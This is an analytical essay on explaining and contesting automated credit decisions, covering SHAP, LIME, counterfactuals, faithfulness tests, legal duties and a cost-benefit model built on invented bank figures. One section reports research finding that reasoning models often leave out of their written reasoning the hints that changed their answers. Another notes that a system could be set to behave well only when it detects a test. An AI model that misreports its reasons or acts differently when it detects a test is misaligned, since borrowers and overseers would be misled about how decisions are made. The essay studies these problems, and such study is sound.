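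Even some important systems don't need to explain every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that statistics could justify an automatic landing system if it had fewer safety incidents than human pilots. Passengers would gain little from an explanation of each smooth landing. The airline should still keep records, because investigators would need them after a crash.

Explaining loan decisions by default has benefits that a right to ask cannot match. Our applicant doesn't have to know she has a right to an explanation, suspect a mistake or feel confident enough to write to a bank. If her letter lists two missed card payments and she has never had a card, she can tell at once that something is wrong. The credit bureau also learns of its mistakes sooner, perhaps before the same fault affects thousands more files.

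These benefits depend on people reading the letters. Someone who gets an explanation with every parking permit, insurance quote and store card may throw away the one that matters. A lender can limit this by explaining refusals and worse terms automatically, and ordinary approvals only on request. Some people who got a loan despite an error in their files would then not get an explanation unless they asked, but the lender would send far fewer unnecessary letters.

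## Whether an explanation would reveal the error

The bank could pay for all this, explain every refusal, and still leave our applicant unable to tell whether it was wrong to refuse her. Demanding an explanation is reasonable only if the explanation can achieve something, and that depends partly on what she wants to do. She may want to plan a better application, in which case she takes it for granted that the refusal was correct. Or she may want to contest the refusal because she believes she would have repaid the loan, and then she needs evidence to overturn the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that researchers have paid far less attention to contesting, although it matters at least as much.

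### How the methods work

Suppose the bureau replaces its points table with a neural network. The network also gives our applicant 570, but it treats missed payments as worse when someone has moved recently. With her other details unchanged, it would give these scores:

| | Eight months at her address | Several years at her address |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments | 570 | 610 |
| No missed payments | 630 | 640 |

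Feature-attribution methods divide the shortfall in a low score among the inputs. SHAP, one of the most popular, uses Shapley values. Our applicant scores 70 points below someone with no missed payments and no recent move. If the program adds the missed payments first, they lower the score by 30, from 640 to 610. If it adds the move first, the missed payments then lower the score by 60, from 630 to 570. SHAP averages the two and attributes 45 points to the missed payments. The same calculation gives 25 for the move.

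LIME, another attribution method, invents applicants who differ slightly from her, runs them through the network and fits a simple formula to their scores. Suppose it uses only the two invented applicants who differ from her in one respect. The formula then blames the missed payments for 60 points and the move for 40. (That makes 100, although she lost only 70, because removing either problem also removes the extra penalty for having both.)

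Counterfactual methods look for a small change that would reverse the decision. There are two here, since she would have passed with no missed payments or with a longer stay. The bank could truthfully tell her about either one.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A tester can check an explanation's faithfulness by making small changes to the input and seeing whether the system responds as the explanation predicts. According to SHAP's figures, a longer stay would have added 25 points, leaving our applicant at 595 and without a loan. The network would actually have given her 610, and the bank would have accepted her. LIME's figures predict the effect of each single change correctly, but they put her score at 670 if both facts had been different. The true score is 640, as SHAP's figures predict. Either explanation can therefore look more faithful, depending on which changes the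 tester tries.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that this problem is general. Some published criteria check whether an explanation predicts changes in the score, as above. Others remove the facts that the explanation names and check that the result changes a lot, or keep only those facts and check that the result stays much the same. The paper proves that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An auditor's choice of criterion therefore partly determines which explanation ranks higher.

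Their main example is a method for writing refusal notices that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. It compares the applicant with an approved one and uses a version of Shapley values to pick the main reasons for refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the model's measure of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would have reduced the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

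Ranking factors by how much changing each one alone would affect the decision can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues still treat faithfulness as meaningful. They think the criteria all require an explanation to describe the model's behaviour accurately, but differ over what exactly the explanation claims. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of this. A refusal notice is about why the bank refused someone instead of approving her, so it makes sense to compare her with a person who only just passed. The Wells Fargo method allows this comparison, though its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant. Considering the purpose helps anyone designing a rule on refusal notices, but it helps our applicant less because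 she doesn't know which comparison the bank used.

Explanations can also be unstable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that two nearly identical people can get very different explanations even when the system treats them the same. It adds that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing a separate program's approximation of the model. That objection is weaker against a counterfactual explanation if the bureau gets it by running the changed application through the real system.

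### When the lender chooses the explanation

Engineers looking for a fault in their own system can examine every reasonable explanation, so having several hardly matters. But a bank that has refused someone chooses which explanation she sees, and it expects her to use that explanation against it.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examined how much choice this leaves the bank, using a public dataset with 20 facts about each of a group of German credit applicants. For a common type of complex model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of these counterfactuals also worked for a simpler model that had reached the same decision.

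The attribution methods gave the bank similar freedom. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. On another dataset, SHAP's explanations of a model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same type of model trained on random labels. The choice of comparison group also mattered. In a made-up example with two groups, comparing a person with everyone instead of with her own group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

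A bank can mislead its customers without lying or tampering with anything, by picking one explanation that is hard to contest from many defensible ones. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, so an inspector cannot prove that the bank chose the wrong explanation. The law does not obviously prevent this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU required companies to describe the procedure they actually applied, but a bank could do so honestly and still choose which counterfactual to mention.

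*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how a dishonest lender could go further and connect the explanation software to a harmless substitute for its biased model. The explanations would then be faithful to the substitute, not to the model that makes the decisions. An inspector could catch this by running applications through the real system. But Bordt and colleagues point out that an inspector who can do that can look for discrimination directly and no longer needs the company's explanations.

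Bordt and colleagues used small public datasets in their experiments, none of which involved a lender trying to mislead anyone. They also expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough to understand directly, although they knew of no research that had tested such models with a hostile provider. If the bureau went back to its points table, it would have far less room to choose an explanation, because it could send her the whole calculation.

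### Reasons written by a language model

A bank that uses a language model to assess applications can also ask it for its reasons. These reasons will usually be fluent, but they may leave out what influenced the decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%.

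Both models are now old, and they were tested with hints in a quiz rather than facts like a missed card payment, so the figures don't show how often a current model would misreport its reasons for refusing a loan. But they are a good reason for a bank not to treat the model's account as a record of what happened. Running the application again with one fact changed is safer.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to ordinary training, which rewards a model for good predictions without tying them to anything people could use as an explanation. Methods that engineers apply after training can succeed, but they are not guaranteed to.

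### An error somewhere nearby

Even if the explanation is perfectly faithful, the applicant may not be able to use it to show that the bank should have lent to her. People usually expect to catch a bad decision by noticing that its explanation conflicts with common sense, a case that Freiesleben and colleagues consider.

Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for nine months instead of eight. One month surely shouldn't matter that much, so the bank should treat the two cases alike, and one of the two decisions must be wrong. But her refusal may be the correct one, and perhaps the bank should refuse people after nine months too.

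Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's score. That seems backwards, and if it is, the model's estimates are wrong for some applicants like her. But its estimate for her may still be right, or the errors may be too small to change any decision.

A third method, Anchors, looks for a rule that almost always determines the result for similar people. It might find that the bank refuses nearly everyone like her who rents, whatever else is true of them. She may think a steady job is reason enough to lend to someone. If she is right, and enough of these renters have steady jobs, the bank is wrongly refusing some of them, though not necessarily her.

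Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of all three results. Even if the person's common sense is correct, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence for reversing a particular decision.

Huang and Grote use a lower standard, under which evidence is good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, even if it would not justify reversing the decision. By that standard, the odd result about nine months might be useful, since a loan officer could review the application.

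But even by that standard, they find that counterfactual explanations often leave out what a person needs. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded her debts as too high for her income. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a lower ratio of debt to income, she can work out that her real ratio is already low enough. If it tells her instead that she would have qualified with a larger deposit, she learns nothing about the mistake. It would be easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

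Discrimination is harder to find. An explanation meant to help a person plan mentions what she can change, but evidence of discrimination usually concerns characteristics she can't, such as her sex or ethnicity. One counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes. The bank would also have to test combinations of characteristics, because a system might reject a black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man. Testing every combination takes three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

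A model can be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's software marks as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. Learning that his diet decided the prediction would help him challenge it only if he knew how veganism and thalassaemia affect iron levels.

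Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the system. Our applicant could ask what would have happened without the missed payments, and then what would have happened if she were a man. The bank would have to limit the number of questions to protect other people's data, and she might waste the ones she gets. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits better than anyone but doesn't know which ones the doctor needs to hear about.

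### Evidence that could overturn the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose asking for three kinds of evidence that bear on the person's own case. The simplest is evidence of a wrong entry in the person's data. If our applicant can prove that the missed payments belong to another woman, and that the system would have accepted her without them, the bank can hardly defend the refusal while still trusting its own model. To prove this, she needs to see her data and be able to run the corrected version through the system.

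The second is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bureau trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse our applicant while 30 would accept her. Whichever answer her data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong. If the bureau picks one of the 100 at random, it has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her.

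The difference in the models' results does not show that the refusal was wrong, and most of them also refuse her application. It seems a better reason for a loan officer to reconsider the application than for the bank to reverse its decision automatically. Training and checking 100 models would also be expensive.

The third is relevant information that the model did not use. Our applicant might have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, which could make an otherwise reasonable refusal unreasonable. The bank usually has no model that includes such facts, so she has to persuade someone that the new job matters enough to change the decision.

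Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this, partly because Article 22 lets them express their point of view. They accept that lenders would object to the cost and to the loss of trade secrets. They reply that the right to contest a decision is nearly meaningless without such evidence, and that a lender who can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

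### Statistics and guarantees

Someone worried about a whole system may learn more from evidence of how well it performs than from explanations of its decisions. Taylor's proposal to judge automated decisions by their results relies on such evidence. Performance evidence is well suited to cases where there is a credible risk of harm, because the risk is spread across many decisions and a regulator can demand the figures without waiting for a borrower to complain.

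A system's overall accuracy will not settle our applicant's case. If a test on 10,000 past applications shows that the system is right 95% of the time, it made 500 mistakes, and we can't tell from the total whether she would be among them. The bank's figures on lower-income women had the same limitation.

The figures can also mislead about the system. Huang and Grote note that past performance is a good guide only while new cases resemble the old ones, so a model tested during a boom may do badly in a recession. Lenders also have no repayment figures for the people they refused. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* points out that an outside audit can reveal some unfairness but cannot certify that there is no more.

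A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a property for every possible input. For instance, the bureau might prove that a higher income never lowers anyone's score if everything else stays the same. Anyone can check this by reading the points table, but engineers would normally have to build the property into a neural network from the start.

Unlike an average, a guarantee covers our applicant personally. It can also be established before the bank uses the system on anyone, so it suits a risk that people fear but can't yet measure. But it covers only properties the bureau has expressed mathematically, and fairness is harder to state precisely than a rule such as "income never counts against you". The proof also assumes the inputs are correct, so the network could satisfy every guarantee while scoring our applicant on another woman's missed payments.

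### Justifying the decision

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that borrowers need a justification of the decision more than an explanation of the model. A judge must set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, and cannot simply say that an expert witness recommended the result. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit bureau should meet a similar standard.

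Some evidence suggests that technical explanations don't satisfy lawyers either. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study was small, with nine usable questionnaires and six interviews.

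Górski finds a legal basis in the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. This threshold is lower than the GDPR's, which requires a decision based solely on automated processing. Under Górski's reading, the bank should tell our applicant which facts it relied on, why they are relevant to repayment and which legal or contractual rules apply, in a form she can act on, rather than give her formulas and weights, which are of little use to her.

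A bank can give reasons like these with every refusal, so a justification suits the view that powerful institutions owe people an account without any trigger. But a good justification may not describe what the system did. "People who have recently missed payments default more often" is a sensible reason for refusing a loan, and the bank could offer it even if the network had reacted to something else. Górski accepts that people can justify a decision differently from how they reached it, as judges do. But an appeal court can review a judge's reasons, and few borrowers will take a bank that far. The justification would be more reliable if the bank also had to show that the facts it cites changed the result.

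### A right to test the system

*Beyond Explanation* proposes a legal right to evidence and supports it with a survey of 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. In the disputes that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, or 93%, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation people received made almost no difference to the outcome. Four people had detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

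These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. One researcher classified all the cases, and another table in the paper counts 13 cases without evidence instead of 11. Lawyers tend to turn down clients who can't prove anything, and people with strong cases are more likely to get evidence. People also counted as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is itself a sign of a good case. *Beyond Explanation* acknowledges most of this and does not claim that evidence causes people to win. Still, the survey suggests that a clear explanation is a poor substitute for evidence in court.

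An adverse decision would trigger the proposed right, so our applicant would not have to prove a loss or a mistake. She would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system that refused her, and could then submit up to 50 altered applications and see the scores. If a change that should not matter turned a refusal into an acceptance, she would have grounds for an appeal, and the bank would have to justify the difference. For people who don't know what to try, a standard set of tests would run automatically.

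People's access would depend on the stakes. They would get full access for decisions about credit, housing, jobs, health care and criminal justice. For insurance, education and the removal of online posts, access would be limited or go through a representative. For advertising and recommendations, people would see only overall statistics. This is a reasonable way to control the cost, and most people would probably never use the right. About 200 million Americans use credit, and they file only about 8 million disputes over their credit files each year.

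A company could program its system to behave well whenever it detected a test, as some carmakers did with exhaust emissions. Regulators would need to make unannounced checks and compare the tested version with the one in use.

A right to test could even uncover the faulty data transfer that deletes our applicant's income, which neither her file nor the bank's overall figures would show. If she enters her true details in the test version and is approved, she knows the bank must have assessed different details.

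## The triggers compared on one lender's decisions

The bank pays for an explanation whether or not it uncovers a mistake. To judge when the expense is worthwhile, let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *q* the chance that explaining a wrong decision leads to its correction, *V* the value of the correction, and *c* the cost of the explanation. An explanation then recovers *p* × *q* × *V* on average, and it is worth giving when

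*p* × *q* × *V* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *q* × *V* gives the break-even chance of error, *c* ÷ (*q* × *V*). Suppose an explanation costs €20, half of the explanations of wrong refusals lead to a correction, and a correction is worth €2,000. Explaining a wrong refusal is then worth €1,000 on average, so it pays to explain refusals if more than 2% of them are wrong.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues reason similarly, though without a formula, about why new doctors have to explain their decisions and experienced ones do not. Explaining leaves less time for patients, but new doctors are more likely to be wrong and their time is worth less. If nobody can do anything about a mistake, *q* is zero and no explanation is worth its cost. The formula also quantifies the trade-off between severity and suspicion, which they left open. If a mistake does ten times as much damage, a tenth of the suspicion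 is enough to justify an explanation.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts use a similar test to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes something from a person. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped a man's disability benefits because they thought he was no longer disabled. He argued that they should have held a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors:

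- the private interest at stake, which is roughly *V*;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards, which are roughly *p* and *q*;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would take, which is roughly *c*.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that most of these decisions depended on doctors' written reports, so a hearing would add little. It also pointed out that the agency already gave people its tentative view and its reasons before stopping their payments, summarised the evidence, and let their representatives see the file. The Court was more willing to do without an expensive hearing because people were already getting a fairly cheap safeguard, an explanation.

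The test binds the government and not private banks, but a legislature could ask the same questions about a bank.

### Five rules for one bank

The following figures are invented. A bank receives 100,000 applications in a year, approves 70,000 and refuses 30,000. Of the refusals, 600 are wrong, and all the approvals are correct. As above, an explanation costs €20, half of the explanations of wrong refusals lead to a correction, and each correction is worth €2,000.

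The bank could explain every decision, or every refusal. It could explain only on request, in which case 3,000 refused people ask, 150 of them wrongly refused. It could explain only when there is a credible risk of harm, in which case it pays €50,000 for an audit that flags 3,000 refusals, 300 of them wrong. Or it could explain only after harm has occurred, in which case 60 people prove that a wrong refusal harmed them.

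| When the bank explains | Explanations | Wrong refusals explained | Cost | Value recovered | Wrong refusals left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 100,000 | 600 | €2,000,000 | €600,000 | 300 |
| Every refusal | 30,000 | 600 | €600,000 | €600,000 | 300 |
| On request | 3,000 | 150 | €60,000 | €150,000 | 525 |
| After an audit | 3,000 | 300 | €110,000 | €300,000 | 450 |
| After proof of harm | 60 | 60 | €1,200 | €60,000 | 570 |

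Waiting for proof of harm recovers €50 for every euro the bank spends, far more than any other rule, but it leaves 570 of the 600 mistakes uncorrected. The audit produces the largest gain after costs, €190,000. Explaining every refusal only breaks even, since exactly 2% of refusals are wrong, but it corrects twice as many mistakes as the audit. Explaining approvals as well costs another €1.4 million and corrects no more mistakes.

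These costs exclude the records and tools that the bank must pay for in advance under every rule. If those cost €100,000 a year, the audit would still be worthwhile, but explaining only on request or only after proof of harm would not.

The bank can also combine an audit with a right to ask. Once the audit has flagged 3,000 refusals, only 300 of the other 27,000 (1.1%) are wrong, so explaining all 27,000 would cost more than it recovered. But applicants who ask for an explanation are more likely than average to have been wrongly refused. If the unflagged applicants are as likely to ask as they would have been without the audit, about 2,660 of them will, including 75 whom the bank wrongly refused, and that 2.8% is enough to justify answering them. The combination therefore does better than either rule alone, although it still leaves about 412 mistakes uncorrected.

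### Changing the figures

The ranking depends heavily on *V*, the value of a correction. Above about €2,400, explaining every refusal produces a larger gain than explaining on request, and above about €3,270 it also beats the audit. An economist could easily misjudge *V* by enough to change the ranking.

If a correction is worth €20,000, the break-even point falls to 0.2%. Explaining every decision then costs €2 million and recovers €6 million. Explaining only refusals would still be better, because it recovers the same €6 million for €600,000. Explaining approvals too would be justified only if at least 140 of the 70,000 contained a mistake that costly, perhaps an interest rate inflated by a stranger's debts.

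For mortgages, €20,000 is a plausible figure. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), Wells Fargo was paying about $77.2 million on some 3,200 mortgage accounts after errors in its formulas led it to deny borrowers easier repayment terms. The average was about $24,000 per account, but the total includes compensation for wrongful foreclosures, which are much worse than an ordinary refusal.

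A cheaper explanation isn't necessarily better. Suppose the bank sends automatic letters for €1 each, but they are so vague that only 5% of wrongly refused applicants get a correction. The break-even point halves to 1%. Sending a letter with every refusal would cost €30,000 and recover €60,000, whereas before it only broke even. A regulator who looked only at the cost of compliance would probably favour these letters, even though they correct only 30 mistakes, compared with 300 before.

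The bank also has to estimate *p*, which is difficult near the break-even point. If it rechecked 1,000 refusals chosen at random and found 20 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3%. The bank would not know whether explaining every refusal was worthwhile, even if its staff could recognise every mistake.

In 2004 the FTC studied, at Congress's request, whether people refused credit should receive the same credit report that the lender had used. The report a person receives can differ from the lender's if the lender was sent a stranger's file. The FTC considered sending the lender's report automatically or on request, and recommended neither for the time being. It reasoned that there would be costs every time, but any benefit would be limited to less than 1% of cases.

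But a 1% chance of a benefit can be enough if the benefit is large, and the FTC had no data to calculate the benefit. Its concerns about cost were more specific. One bureau said its database would grow from 210 million files to 5 billion records. Several lenders warned identity thieves could steal reports that people had not asked for and were not expecting. Explanations by default can therefore harm the people they are meant to help, and *c* should include that harm.

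### One fault behind many refusals

So far, each explanation has helped only the person who received it. But if all 600 wrong refusals had the same cause, such as the bureau matching files by name alone, a single explanation could lead to all of them being corrected.

From at least 2011 until April 2018, Wells Fargo's calculations overstated the legal fees on some mortgages, which made borrowers who qualified for easier terms appear not to qualify. Fortune (2018) reported that, by the bank's own count, it had wrongly turned down 870 customers, about 545 of whom later lost their homes. If the bank had told each of them what legal fees it had assumed, a borrower who had the lawyer's bill might have noticed the discrepancy years earlier.

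Suppose each explanation of one of the 600 wrong refusals has a 1% chance of leading someone to the fault they share. Correcting all 600 is worth €1.2 million, so the first explanation is worth €12,000 on average, compared with €1,000 if it can help only its recipient. The chance that somebody finds the fault is 45% if the bank explains 60 wrong refusals, 78% if it explains 150, 95% if it explains 300, and nearly 100% if it explains all 600.

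Every rule that covers only refusals is now worth at least what it costs, and explaining a moderate number of refusals achieves most of the benefit. Explaining every refusal would cost €490,000 more than the audit and raise the chance of finding the fault by about five percentage points, which is worth only about €56,000. This favours explaining a well-chosen sample when the likely mistakes are systematic. When they are one-off errors in people's files, as in our applicant's case, explaining a sample helps only the people in it.

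However, a lender can find a fault and fail to fix it. The CFPB found that Wells Fargo had noticed the problem in late 2013, wrongly concluded that it did not affect anyone's chances, and tried to correct the calculation. The bank did not realise until March 2018 that the correction had failed. An outsider with an explanation might have been harder to satisfy than the bank was.

### How many people ask

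The invented example assumes that 10% of refused applicants ask for an explanation. An old American study suggests that this is close. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, working for the credit bureaus' trade association, followed 15,703 people whom five lenders had refused in 1991. According to the FTC's 2004 report, 8% of them requested their credit report and 2% disputed something in it. Lenders reversed 36 refusals, or 2.9% of those in which the applicant had requested a report, compared with 2.5% in the example.

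At €2,000 per correction, about €59 would have been recovered per request in the study, so answering each one for €20 would have been worthwhile. These people asked for their files, not an explanation, but their refusal notices had prompted them to ask. We can't tell from the study how many mistakes there were in the other 92% of cases. Some of those people may have known the refusal was fair, and others may not have known what to look for.

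Rates elsewhere can be much lower. South Koreans have a right to request an explanation of their credit score and to object to it. *Don't Request Credit Score Correction When Taking a Loan* (Sim, 2022) reports on a study by the National Assembly's research office, which found that two credit bureaus received a combined 9,750 such requests and objections in 2020 and 6,591 in 2021, in a country of more than 40 million adults. Many adults had no reason to ask, but the research office attributed the low numbers to people not knowing that the right existed. Even in the busiest year, no more than about 2.7% of adults used their right to check their score for free.

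American health insurance provides better data on appeals, though the figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on the federal government's insurance website. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of these, or about 0.3%. Insurers upheld about two-thirds of the appealed denials. In an earlier KFF survey, only 40% of people believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

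People appeal more often when an insurer refuses to approve a treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that people appealed 11.5% of these denials in private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. The reversal rate for 2025 was 67%, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*.

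Insurers reversed about 9% of all their denials in 2024 (11.5% were appealed, and 80.7% of those were reversed). The 80.7% rate can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The true error rate could be well above 9%, since some people with good cases never appealed, or somewhat below it, since insurers may have reversed some reasonable denials after seeing new evidence.

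The reversal rate in *Mathews v. Eldridge* also depended on which decisions each side counted. It was 58.6% among decisions that people appealed after a first review, 12.2% among all denials, and 3.3% when reversals at the first review were excluded. The U.S. Supreme Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive. At a break-even point of 2%, any of them would justify an explanation, but at 5%, the 3.3% figure would not.

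Many people do object when a company gives them a way to. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must let users challenge decisions to remove their posts or suspend their accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. The Commission doesn't give the total number of decisions, so the appeal rate could be low.

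The value of a right to an explanation on request depends on how many people ask and which people ask. If only 300 of our bank's refused applicants ask, and 5% of them were wrongly refused, as before, the bank spends €6,000 and recovers €15,000. Each explanation is as worthwhile as before, but more than 590 of the 600 mistakes remain. If everybody asks, the rule becomes the same as explaining every refusal and the gain disappears. Explaining on request does well in the table only because people whom the bank has wrongly refused are more likely to ask. If asking depends more on confidence than on having a good case, the bank will mostly be giving explanations to confident people.

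### What the sums leave out

The formula gives no value to explaining a correct decision. In the example, 29,400 people were correctly refused, and many of them would like to know how to qualify next time. This is part of the informed self-advocacy that Vredenburgh defends. If an explanation were worth €5 to each of them, explaining every refusal would gain €147,000 instead of breaking even.

The calculation also leaves out mistakes that explanations would prevent. A bank that knows it must explain every refusal may check its data more carefully. If this prevented 60 of the 600 wrong refusals, it would save those applicants €120,000. Half of the other 540 would still be corrected, which would be worth €540,000, so the total benefits would exceed the €600,000 cost by €60,000. Nobody has good figures for this deterrent effect, but even a small one would change the result.

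The sums also combine costs and benefits that fall on different people. The bank pays for the explanation, and the applicant gets most of the benefit. If the bank makes only €200 from each loan it grants after a correction, its break-even point is 20%, ten times society's, so it would explain very few refusals unless a law required more. It might also pass the cost on to its customers. Explaining every refusal would add about €8.60 to the cost of each of the 70,000 loans, including loans to people who can barely afford them. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about welfare benefits, that money spent on protecting people who turn out not to qualify may leave less for those who do.

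Individual losses vary widely around the €2,000 average. One wrongly refused applicant may borrow elsewhere the next day, while another may lose her home. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the majority held that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape procedures. Justice Brennan's dissent described what had reportedly happened to Eldridge after his benefits stopped: his home went into foreclosure, the family's furniture was repossessed, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The Court said that someone who won an appeal would receive the missing payments, but accepted that this could take more than a year.

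Some claims to an explanation don't depend on whether its benefit exceeds its cost. If the bank refused a woman because of her race, it would be a poor answer to tell her that finding this out would have cost €20 and recovered only €15. Someone who thinks that giving reasons is part of treating people with respect will say the same about ordinary refusals. Adding a price for dignity to *V* would require an arbitrary figure and would imply that a bank could buy the right to treat people without respect.

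The Supreme Court weighed costs but said that financial cost alone did not settle what procedure a person was due. A legislature that regards an explanation as a right can still use the formula to choose how to provide it. If a clear letter leads to as many corrections as a telephone call and costs a tenth as much, sending the letter doesn't violate anyone's right.
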